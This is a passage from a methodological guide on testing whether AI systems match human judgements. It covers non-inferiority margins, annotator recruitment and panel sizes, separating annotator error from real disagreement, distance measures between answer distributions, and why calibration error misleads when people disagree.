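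If neither is feasible, the evaluator should not widen the margin to make the test easier to run. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects this practice. If no feasible trial can rule out a difference that matters, the researchers should admit that they cannot show what they set out to show.

EMA also objects to using a fraction such as one half as sufficient justification for a margin, because half of a large effect may be a serious loss. On items that split the pool 95 to 5, two people agree about 90% of the time, and a coin flip agrees with them 50% of the time. A margin of half that gap, about 20 percentage points, would admit a system that agreed with people only 71% of the time. The evaluator still has to ask what harm a given shortfall would do. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority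 trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests a consistency check: if researchers in a field treat an advantage of some size as noteworthy, they cannot dismiss a shortfall of the same size as trivial.

Researchers and regulators disagree about whether a system's practical advantages, such as low cost, justify a wider margin. Calderon and colleagues include an allowance for cost in their test: 0.1 when the system would replace crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. The EMA does not accept a new drug's assumed advantages as grounds for a wider margin, and wants researchers to demonstrate them separately. The FDA is more lenient if a trial has shown the advantage. It takes little evidence to show that a language model is cheaper than an expert, so the allowance seems defensible when deciding whether to use a model or hire a person. But passing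 only because of the allowance shows that a system is worth its price, which is a weaker claim than that it is as good as a person.

The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the data, since almost any result can pass if the margin is chosen afterwards. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineering and computing researchers, recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a known noise level, instead of picking a round number.

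When nobody can justify a margin in advance, *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) recommends reporting the smallest margin at which the system would have passed. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) works out when margins computed from the data remain statistically valid. The smallest passing margin shows how tightly the data limit the difference, but someone must still judge whether that is tight enough. In the made-up task, a system that flips a coin could have a smallest passing margin of 0.03, even though that looks impressively small.

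Margins can also add up over successive comparisons. Axelsson describes how one treatment may be non-inferior to a second, and the second to a third, while the first is much worse than the third. The same could happen if an evaluator approved one system by comparing it with people, then used that system's labels as the standard for the next, so each new system needs its own comparison with people.

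Finally, a margin that suits careful annotators may be too wide for careless ones. The FDA warns that sloppy work tends to hide differences between treatments. This makes an ordinary trial harder to pass, but it can let an inferior treatment pass a non-inferiority trial. If the people in the made-up task clicked at random on 30% of the items, their agreement with one another would fall from 0.52 to just under 0.51. The coin flip would then score within 0.01 of a person and pass under a margin that had excluded it before.

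## Collect the human judgements

Evaluators have to choose the people, questions and panel sizes before they collect the first judgement, and those choices depend on which claim they want to test. They cannot later calculate an answer they never asked for, or work out who gave an answer if nobody recorded it.

### Whom to recruit

A panel is a sample, so the evaluator first has to state which population it represents. This might be licensed radiologists for a tool that reads scans, or the users of one website for a comment filter. People who do paid tasks online are easy to recruit, but they may judge differently from either group.

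Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022), in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*, analysed 6,393 pairings of a photograph with a label. Five people said whether each label fitted its photograph, answering "yes", "no" or "don't know". For the label "muffin", many people answered "yes" and many "no", but very few answered "don't know". The researchers suggest that nationality may explain this. In the United States and Canada a muffin is a sweet snack like a cupcake, while in Britain it is a flat, savoury round of bread. If so, the disagreement came from the word's two meanings rather than from carelessness or uncertainty.

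Suppose that 90% of British people and 10% of Americans would accept the label for a picture of the savoury kind. An all-American panel would give about 10% "yes" answers, an all-British panel 90%, and a half-and-half panel 50%. Each figure would be right for a pool with the same mix of people, so the evaluator should fix the mix of recruits in advance to match the pool, or weight the answers afterwards if one group is over-represented. D3code, a dataset of remarks rated for offensiveness, is an example of extensive recruitment, with 4,309 raters from 21 countries, balanced by age and gender.

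### What to ask

The most common format is *forced choice*, in which the annotator must pick one answer. It is quick, but the answer doesn't show whether the annotator was certain or guessing.

Adding a "don't know" option separates out some of the guesses, but evaluators must then decide how to count the "don't know" answers. In the photograph data, neither "yes" nor "no" got three of the five votes on 993 pairings (16%). If two people say yes, one says no and two say they don't know, dropping the last two answers turns an undecided panel into a two-to-one majority. It is usually better to keep "don't know" as a separate answer and let the system give it too.

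An annotator who answers "don't know" may be unable to judge, or may think that two answers are equally good. To record the second case, the evaluator can ask for every answer that seems reasonable. On a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option records the same thing, provided the instructions say to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. With three possible answers, a person might accept any of seven combinations, so one extra option is not enough.

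Confidence ratings add information without changing the question. They are most useful when panels are small. Liu and Okatani include them in their model of how people divide on each pair. However, people use confidence scales differently, so one person's 70 may be another's 90.

### How forced choice can select the wrong judge

The answer format can change which system ranks first. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies automated judges, language models that rate the output of other AI systems in place of people. Developers usually choose a judge by how well it matches human raters when both must pick a single answer. But a person who finds two answers reasonable still has to pick one, and a judge may choose between them differently.

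A made-up remark shows how this misleads. Suppose 30% of people think that only "toxic" fits the remark, 20% think that only "not toxic" fits, and 50% would accept either. When they have to choose, four in five of those who accept either say "not toxic". "Toxic" then gets 30% + 10% = 40% of the forced choices, although 80% of people think it a reasonable answer. Two judges rate the same remark many times:

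| | Says "toxic" when forced to choose | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 80% |
| Judge A | 40% | 40% |
| Judge B | 80% | 80% |

Judge A never accepts both answers. Judge B accepts both as often as people do, but picks "toxic" whenever it has to choose one. On forced choices, A matches people perfectly and B is off by 40 points. But if a platform wants to hide any remark that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, B would hide this remark, as the platform intends, and A would leave it up.

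Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by their own method, which accounts for items with more than one reasonable answer. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), compared nine models on 11 rating tasks and found that the usual method selected judges up to 31% worse. Both figures come from unfavourable cases, so a typical loss may be much smaller.

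In their model, a person making a forced choice has a set of answers they would consistently endorse, may misreport that set through inattention, and then picks one answer from it. The researchers assume that everybody makes mistakes at the same rate and picks in the same way. This is doubtful for toxicity, where some people readily give the benefit of the doubt and others don't. But the main difficulty does not depend on that assumption. Even if nobody makes mistakes, when 40% of people choose an answer, anywhere from 40% to 100% of them may find it reasonable. Forced choices alone cannot narrow that range, so at least some annotators have to say which answers they would accept.

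### Who judges which items

An evaluator can have the same people judge every item, or use different people for different items. In DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations rated for safety, all 123 raters judged every conversation. Crowdsourced datasets usually use different people, because few people will work through thousands of items.

With a fixed panel, in which the same people judge every item, the evaluator can compare one person with another without worrying that one of them had harder items. But the panel's habits then affect every result. Suppose people differ in how readily they call remarks toxic, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of a five-person panel will typically differ from the pool's by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, no matter how many items the panel judges. If 1,000 items each have their own five people, the corresponding error is about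 0.14 points.

According to Omar and colleagues, the tests by Calderon and colleagues and by He and colleagues both require the same annotators to judge every item. Of the 20 datasets in Omar and colleagues' study, 11 don't meet this requirement.

The evaluator should record who gave each answer, using an anonymous code, even if different people judge different items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what goes wrong without such codes. They resampled real annotations to simulate two systems, one that answered as people do and one with 30% of its answers randomly altered, and asked how many human annotations an evaluator would need to show that the unaltered system was better.

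In one dataset, people had judged social media comments in batches of 20. When the simulation ignored who had judged which comments, 500 annotations seemed to be enough to separate the systems by accuracy. When it kept each batch's annotators together, 1,000 were too few and 2,500 were enough. On DICES, with 5,000 annotations, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045 once the simulation tracked each person across items. Twenty answers from one strict annotator carry less information about the pool than twenty answers from twenty people, so an analysis that treats them the same will overstate the certainty of its results.

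### More items or more annotators per item

If 60% of the pool would give a certain answer to an item, the share in a panel of K people will typically differ from 60% by roughly √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ K), the standard error. Halving this error takes four times as many people, because it is inversely proportional to the square root of K.

The picture reverses if the evaluator wants an average over all items, such as the overall rate of "toxic" answers. Extra people on one item then reveal nothing about the other items. The last column below assumes that the true shares vary around 0.5 from item to item, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that each item has different annotators:

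| Annotators per item | Items | Standard error, one item split 60 to 40 | Standard error, average over items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 333 | 0.28 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.065 |

With three annotators, the estimated share for one item is nearly useless, since it can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This affects any measure of how far a system's predicted shares are from the human ones. If the true share were 60%, a system that predicted exactly 60% would still appear to miss by an average of 23 percentage points against panels of three, 12 against panels of ten, and 4 against panels of 100. Adding more items would make the estimates of these average gaps more precise but would not reduce the gaps.

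Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed budget. They fitted a statistical model to each of several datasets and used it to simulate human answers, a system that answered in the human proportions, and a second system whose proportions were mixed with 30% random noise. For budgets from 100 to 50,000 annotations, they recorded whether a test could show that the first system was better. They used two measures, among others. One was accuracy, the share of items on which the system's most common answer matched the most common human answer. The other, total variation, compared the whole spread of answers. The table gives the smallest budget that worked and, in brackets, the number of annotators per item that gave the lowest p-value at that budget:

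| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness (D3code) | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that more items help when the aim is to match the majority opinion, and more annotators per item help when the aim is to capture the range of opinion. They add that the usual three to five annotators per item are often too few, and that about 1,000 annotations can be enough if they are divided well between items and annotators per item.

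The advice is broadly sound, but the small budgets should be used with caution. At 120 annotators per item, 1,000 annotations cover eight comments. At 240 per item, 250 annotations cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because the worse system has the same amount of noise mixed in on every item. A real system may do well on most comments and badly on sarcastic ones, and eight comments might include no sarcasm. The researchers also did not check their results on newly collected data, because collecting it would have cost too much.

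The preference for one annotator per item when measuring accuracy comes partly from how the simulation was set up. The simulated systems also gave K answers per item, and the simulation took the most common one. With a large K, the noisy system's most common answer is usually the same as the better system's, so voting hides the noise that the test is meant to detect. An evaluator who collects one answer from each system would not have this problem.

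In the later simulations, which resampled real annotations, Pandita and colleagues found that the best number of annotators per item for accuracy was 40 on DICES and 100 on D3code. Tracking individual annotators across items cannot fully explain these numbers, because the best number for DICES was also 40 when the simulation ignored identities. One annotator per item was still best for the social media comments. But when the researchers reduced DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for the comments, which suggests that the small number of distinct raters had influenced the earlier result.

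Other studies also differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or rate more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make comparisons between systems more repeatable. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) finds that rankings are more stable with one rating on each document than with two ratings on half as many documents. That study had only three ratings per item to draw on, so its results don't show whether ten or 100 would have helped.

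An evaluator probably needs many annotators per item to predict how a population will divide or to draw conclusions about a particular contested item. Ten is a bare minimum, and 50 to 100 is much better. For an average over items, such as how often a system agrees with people, it is more efficient to use many items with a few annotators per item. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, panels of three used annotations most efficiently for testing whether a system can replace one annotator.

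An evaluator who wants both can have three people judge every item and 100 people judge a random subset. If the subset contains only the items on which the first three people disagreed, it will exaggerate how divided the pool is.

### Separating error from legitimate disagreement

Control questions are the easiest way to check for carelessness. The evaluator mixes in questions whose answers almost everyone agrees on and excludes annotators who miss too many. Suppose annotators must answer at least eight of ten yes-or-no control questions correctly. A careful person who gets 5% of items wrong will pass about 99% of the time, while someone who answers at random will pass about 5% of the time.

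The check fails badly if the control questions are open to dispute. If 20% of careful annotators would disagree with the official answer to each question, and it is a different 20% each time, the same rule excludes about a third of careful annotators. If it is the same 20% every time, the rule excludes that whole group, and the panel looks more united than the pool it was drawn from. Excluding people because they often disagree with the majority has the same effect. The rule should consider agreement only on questions whose answers do not depend on opinion.

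Control questions help identify careless annotators, but they don't detect the occasional slips of careful ones. To find those slips, the evaluator can ask the same person the same question again, after enough time that they are unlikely to remember their first answer. Each annotator needs a code so that the two answers can be matched. A changed answer may reflect a slip or real uncertainty, so some researchers also ask for reasons.

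Weber-Genzel and colleagues had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences and write a one-sentence reason for each label. Annotators could give a pair more than one label, and they produced 1,933 labels with reasons in total. At least a month later, all four judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it.

Annotators stood by 89% of their own labels, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 83% of the labels. The researchers counted a label as an error only if nobody who had given it to that pair stood by their reason for it. Removing these errors reduced the average number of different labels per pair from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the variation in place.

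Using the other annotators' verdicts instead reduced the number of labels further, to 1.28, and raised Krippendorff's alpha to 0.69. This is not necessarily an improvement, because letting two colleagues remove a label that its author still defends amounts to majority voting. Of the 153 "neutral" labels that failed at least one check, 92 failed only because peers rejected them.

The two checks can also disagree in the opposite direction. In one text, newspapers might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the annotators had to decide whether it followed that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction because the price in the text was in cents, not dollars. Two colleagues accepted this reason, but the annotator rejected it on second reading, presumably after noticing that a lowest price does not rule out a higher one.

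An author's own verdict is therefore the better evidence of error, though it isn't perfect. Annotators saw the other reasons before judging their own, so some may have been persuaded out of a defensible view. The four annotators were also a narrow group of master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. The method is slow, too. Each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per pair of sentences across all four.

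Chew and colleagues later used the same two rounds to estimate how difficult each pair was and how the annotators' stable habits differed. Most evaluations can reasonably use control questions throughout, show every annotator a small share of the items twice, and ask for the reasons behind judgements on a random sample. The sample gives an estimate of how much of the disagreement is error, although it can't remove the errors from every item.

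### What each test needs

The tests make different demands on the data:

| Test | Annotators per item | Who judges | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the spread of human answers | At least 10, preferably 50 or more | Different people may judge different items | Repeated answers or stated probabilities from the system |
| Liu and Okatani's test of a whole sequence of answers | Enough to estimate how people divide on each pair | Different people may judge different pairs | Confidence ratings, if panels are small |
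| Calderon and colleagues' test against a held-out annotator | At least 3 | The same people on every item, with codes | A margin set in advance |
| He and colleagues' test of equivalence within a panel | Several | The same people on every item, with codes | A second group of people, to set the margin |
| Omar and colleagues' test of replacement within a panel | At least 3 | Different people may judge different items, without codes | About 100 items, and human agreement of at least 0.2 |
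| Comparison of outlines or measurements | At least 2 experts | Preferably the same experts on every scan | Each expert's own outline, not only a merged one |
| Omar and colleagues' test repeated for separate groups | At least 3 from each group | Members of every group on each item | A record of each annotator's group |

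## Compare the system with the spread of human answers

To test whether a system reproduces the spread of human answers, the evaluator compares the distribution of people's answers to each item with the distribution of the system's answers. Measuring the distance between the two distributions is easier than estimating how much distance sampling error alone would produce, or getting a meaningful distribution from the system.

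### Measures of distance

Suppose six of ten annotators rate a remark as not offensive, three as somewhat offensive and one as very offensive. The system gives these answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. For each answer, p is the share of annotators who gave it and q is the system's probability for it.

*Cross-entropy* is the sum of −p × ln q over the answers:

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.2 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.214 + 0.483 + 0.230 = 0.927

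Lower scores are better, and an exact copy of the human split would get the lowest possible score, 0.898. This minimum is the *entropy* of the split, which rises as people divide more evenly. Subtracting it from the system's score gives the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is 0.029 here and would be zero for an exact copy.

*Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, which here is 0.65, 0.25 and 0.1. The KL divergence to this average is 0.0067 from the human distribution and 0.0072 from the system's. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of these two values, 0.007. It cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693.

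*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Here it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) = 0.1, so one annotator in ten would have to change their answer to make the distributions match.

*Wasserstein distance* is for ordered scales and also counts how far answers would have to move along the scale to make the two distributions match. To compute it, we add the absolute differences between their running totals at each point. The totals are 0.6 and 0.7 at the first point and both 0.9 at the second, so the distance is 0.1 + 0 = 0.1.

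Other systems facing the same ten annotators would score as follows:

| System's probabilities | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (exact copy) | 0.898 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.927 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | infinite | 0.037 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.099 | 0.053 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0 (modal answering) | infinite | 0.164 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

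Cross-entropy heavily favours systems that leave some probability on every answer. A system that gives "very offensive" zero probability gets an infinite score because one person chose that answer. Evaluators usually replace the zero with a small number, but then the score depends on which number they choose. In the third row, the score would be about 1.04 with 0.01 and 1.50 with 0.0001. Jensen–Shannon divergence also penalises the missing answer, but only mildly.

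Total variation is the same for the second and third rows, since each has a tenth of the answers in the wrong place. Wasserstein distance differs between them, because moving an answer from "very" to "not offensive" takes two steps.

Cross-entropy scores are also misleading when compared across items. Lower is better, but a perfect prediction of a 60-to-40 split scores 0.673, while a prediction of 80% when the true share is 95% scores 0.292. KL divergence corrects this, giving 0 and 0.094. The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competition used cross-entropy in its first two editions. The third edition replaced it with Wasserstein distance for ordered scales and Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation, for the rest (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

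Total variation is usually the easiest measure to interpret, but Wasserstein distance is better for ratings. Both need reasonably large panels.

### Why zero is the wrong target

If two evaluators each draw ten people from the same pool, whose answers split 60 to 40, their panels will differ by 0.17 on average in total variation. A system whose ten answers are random draws from the same split will also differ from a panel by 0.17 on average. If the system instead states the 60% probability directly, the average distance falls to about 0.12, because only the panel's share then varies by chance. The average distance that remains even when the system is perfect is the *sampling floor*. A system that scores zero on item after item has matched the chance makeup of the panel, so the evaluator should suspect that it had seen the answers.

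A *split-panel baseline* is one way to allow for this. The evaluator randomly divides each item's annotators into two halves, then scores both the first half and the system against the second half. Repeating this with many random divisions makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) also uses separate groups, because a ceiling calculated from the same annotations that serve as the test would partly fit their noise.

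Beating the other half of the panel is easy if the halves are small. For a pool split 60 to 40, the average distances are:

| Compared with a half-panel | Halves of 5 | Halves of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The other half-panel | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| System that states 60% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| System that states 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| System that states 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When each half of the panel has five people, a system that always answers 50% comes closer to one half's result than the other half does, but only because its answer doesn't vary by chance. It does worse than people when each half has 50. A fairer comparison would draw as many answers from the system as there are people in each half, but with only five of each, the evaluator would need many items to detect a modest error.

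In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) built a similar baseline from ChaosNLI, the dataset with 100 annotators per sentence pair. They drew 20 of the 100 votes and compared them with all 100. The errors of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, reached much higher values than those of the 20-vote samples. Because the 20 votes were also among the 100, the baseline slightly understates human error, but this overlap is far too small an effect to explain the gap.

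The same reasoning applies if the evaluator measures correlation with people's average ratings. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) tests a model that predicts how safe a street looks in a photograph. Across 2,000 random divisions of the raters into halves, the two halves' average ratings had a mean correlation of 0.356. Correcting for the halves' smaller size gives an estimated reliability of 0.525 for the full set of raters. No model can be expected to have a correlation with the full set's average ratings higher than the square root of that reliability, which is a little over 0.7. The model's correlation of 0.262 was low even compared with this ceiling, at just over a third of it.

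Squared distance makes the correction simpler. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses the fact that a random group of m people has an average squared distance of J/m from the pool, where J is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If the pool really is split 60%, 30% and 10%, J is 1 − 0.36 − 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.54. The system that gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has a squared distance of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so it is as close to the pool as a random group of 0.54/0.02 = 27 people would be on average.

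But ten annotators can't establish that the pool is split that way. To remove the expected sampling error of a panel of K people, we subtract J/(K − 1) from the observed distance, with J calculated from the panel's own shares. Here the correction is 0.54/9 = 0.06, which is larger than the observed distance of 0.02, so the item provides no evidence that the system is wrong. The corrected distance for a single item can be negative, as it is here, but its average over many items is an unbiased estimate of the system's true squared distance, provided each item's annotators are a random sample from the pool.

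The evaluator can test whether that average corrected distance is below a margin. On a yes-or-no question, an error of 10 percentage points gives a squared distance of 0.02. With that margin, the system passes if the upper end of a 90% bootstrap interval for the average is below 0.02.

Small panels can also make total variation favour exaggeration. Suppose 80% of the pool would say "yes" to each item, and one person has judged each. A system that states 80% is off by 0.2 when that person says "yes" and 0.8 when they say "no", which averages 0.32. A system that states 100% is off by 0.20 on average. With three annotators per item, the exaggerated answer still scores slightly better (0.200 against 0.205). Squared distance and cross-entropy avoid this fault because the true share gets the best expected score whatever the panel's size.

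### Getting a distribution from the system

**Output probabilities.** A classifier computes a probability for each possible answer, and a language model computes one for each possible next word. These numbers are easy to read off, but they may not estimate the share of people who would give each answer. A classifier trained on majority labels learns how likely each answer is to be the majority label. If a pool of people is known to be split 60 to 40, the more common answer is almost certain to win a large vote, so the classifier should give it a probability near 100% rather than 60%. If a language model reasons before it answers, that reasoning may already have determined the answer by the time the model writes the word whose probability the evaluator reads.

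**Repeated sampling.** The evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers. Ten answers are as noisy as a panel of ten people, and a rare answer often won't appear among them. The result also depends on *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If a model would give the one-word answer "yes" 80% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would do so about 88% of the time at 0.7.

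The evaluator can ask a language model what percentage of annotators would give each answer. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with repeated sampling, which puts the same question to the model many times and counts its answers. The comparison covered 120 matched set-ups, on datasets of hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. The stated percentages were closer than sampling to the human split in 92.5% of set-ups on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items that annotators had disagreed on. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label.

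The comparison was somewhat unfair to sampling. Ni and colleagues asked the model for the most likely human label, so a model that answered perfectly would give the same label all ten times. They also sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7, which makes answers less varied than a temperature of 1 would. Their result is a good reason to ask for percentages, but it doesn't show how well sampling would work if each prompt asked the model to answer as one randomly chosen person.

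The wording of a request for percentages matters too. "How likely is it that this is hate speech?" asks for the model's confidence, while "What share of people would call this hate speech?" asks about disagreement. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three language models for the probability of each category. They then compared these probabilities, and the single most probable category, with the votes of human annotators. The figures are average Jensen–Shannon divergences:

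| Model | Opinion in news: probabilities | Opinion in news: single answer | Hate speech: probabilities | Hate speech: single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The probabilities were closer to people's votes in every case, so they contain information about those votes that a single answer leaves out. The gain was much smaller for hate speech. Each news sentence had only five annotators, and some of the comments had only two, so sampling error accounts for part of the remaining distance.

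A system can **simulate annotators** by predicting how each one would answer and adding up the predictions. This works well if annotators disagree because of stable differences, such as one being stricter than another. It fails if they disagree because each is unsure. Suppose each of ten annotators has a 60% chance of calling a remark offensive. The best single prediction for each is "offensive", so the simulated panel splits 10 to 0. Predicting a probability for each annotator and averaging the probabilities would avoid the problem.

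Polling different models is a poor substitute for polling a varied panel of people. Li and colleagues collected one answer per item from each of 32 language models and compared the models' votes with those of the 100 people in ChaosNLI. By squared distance, the 32 models came as close to the human distribution as 2.3 people would on one part of the dataset, 3.4 on another and 3.8 on the third. On a set of online comments rated for toxicity, a different panel of 32 models came only as close as 1.5 people would. The models tended to make the same errors, so adding more would hardly help. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would come no closer than about four people would on any part of ChaosNLI.

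### Why ordinary calibration misleads

Evaluators often check a system's probabilities for *calibration*, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. They usually summarize calibration with *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

Calibration error is misleading when "correct" means matching the majority label. Suppose human answers split 60 to 40 on every item, and a system predicts that split exactly. It gives the majority label a probability of 60%, so its confidence is 60%. Its top answer always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100% and its calibration error is 0.40. To reduce that error to zero, the system would have to give the majority label a probability of 100%, as if everyone agreed.

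Baan and colleagues demonstrated this on ChaosNLI. A perfect copy of the human distribution had an ECE of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. They then applied *temperature scaling* to RoBERTa, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same rule. RoBERTa's ECE fell to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from people fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched people almost exactly on fewer items.

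Expected calibration error (ECE) can give a better score to the system that is further from the human answers. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained one model on majority labels and another on the full human distributions. The first had the better ECE (0.036 against 0.098), although the second was closer to the human answers on every measure that used the whole distribution.

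ECE against majority labels is still useful if the evaluator wants to know how often a system's answer will match the consensus. Ni and colleagues point out that this is a different ability from predicting disagreement. If people split 60 to 40 on an item, a model that is 100% confident in the majority answer can be perfectly calibrated against majority labels while giving no probability to the answer that 40% of people chose.

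### How close current systems come

Fifteen teams submitted predictions to the 2025 edition of LeWiDi. In one task, they predicted the distribution of answers to each item, and in the other, each annotator's answer. Lower scores are better, and the simplest baseline to beat gave every item the distribution most common in the training data:

| Dataset | Measure | Best team | Most common distribution | Random |
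|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated 1 to 6 | Wasserstein | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |
| Irony, yes or no | Manhattan | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Paraphrases, rated −5 to 5 | Wasserstein | 0.983 | 3.231 | 3.350 |
| Inference, three labels | Manhattan, averaged over labels | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.676 |

The table has no human baseline, which makes the irony result especially hard to judge. The irony items had about five annotators each. If the wider pool of annotators were split 80 to 20 on every item, a system that predicted that split exactly would still score 0.26. If the split were 60 to 40, it would score 0.33. The winning 0.422 may therefore be much closer to the best attainable score than it looks.

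The large gains on paraphrases and inference also call for caution, because the same four people annotated every item in those two datasets. A system could learn the habits of those four without learning how answers would divide in a wider pool. In all four datasets, every annotator in the test set had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether systems can predict the answers of annotators who were not in the training data.

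The three leading teams all built their distributions from predictions of individual annotators. The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a language model as many of an annotator's earlier answers as possible and asked it to predict the next one. The runner-up used ten examples per annotator. Its paper, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also reports that adding up individual predictions gives competitive distributions. Earlier answers helped Opt-ICL a great deal, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Some smaller models benefited from demographics, particularly nationality and ethnicity.

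Predictions of individual answers can be useful taken together even if they aren't very accurate. On irony, Opt-ICL predicted individual answers wrongly 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most frequent label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline.

A separate competition, EXIST, applies the same approach to sexism in memes and short videos. In 2026, 122 teams took part, and 523 of their 1,306 submissions predicted distributions. EXIST also scores single answers against majority labels, but that ranking drops items without a clear enough majority, while scoring against distributions keeps these items, on which people were most divided.

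Ni and colleagues tested whether training language models to reason makes them better at predicting disagreement among people. They compared ordinary chatbots with models such as DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason by solving problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming problems. On items that had divided people, the reasoning models came closer to the human split than the chatbots did in only 9 of 50 comparisons. Results on randomly chosen items were mixed. Making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped.

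Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because ordinary chatbots usually improved when told to think step by step. In the sample of reasoning that the researchers read, the reasoning models usually worked from the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines in the same way. The ordinary chatbots' reasoning took more account of differences in people's backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may make a model more likely to treat other problems as if they had one too.

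The harm was modest, however. With no worked examples in the prompt, the reasoning models were on average about 2 to 5 percentage points further from people than ordinary chatbots that reasoned step by step. On four of the five datasets, they were closer to people than ordinary chatbots that answered immediately. Ni and colleagues tested models available by early 2025, and Wang and Li switched off extra reasoning in the newer models they tested, so neither study shows whether the problem persists in current reasoning models.

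None of the models did well on the divided items. The researchers had selected items on which the minority held between a third and half of the votes, so a system that answered 50% every time would have been off by at most 17 points. The language models' average errors were between 19 and 29 points. Part of the error comes from how the items were chosen, since a small panel can split almost evenly when the pool it was drawn from doesn't. Still, a score on selected items needs to be compared with the score of a constant guess.

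Much smaller models did better after training on thousands of items with several human labels each. On random samples, one of them, DeBERTa, came closer to the human answers than the best language model did on four of the five datasets. The exception was the dataset of preferences between chatbot replies.

### Training on soft labels

In *soft-label training*, a model learns to predict the share of people who chose each answer instead of the majority label. The extra annotations cost money, so researchers compare soft-label training with *label smoothing*, which needs none. Smoothing takes the same amount of probability from the majority label on every item and spreads it evenly over all the answers.

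Kohli trained models on 2,179 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI and tested them on 467 others. *Entropy correlation* measures whether a model's predictions are most evenly spread on the items that divide people most:

| Training labels | Accuracy | KL divergence from people | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.769 | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothed, moderate amount | 0.764 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
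| Soft, from 100 people | 0.778 | 0.136 | 0.643 |

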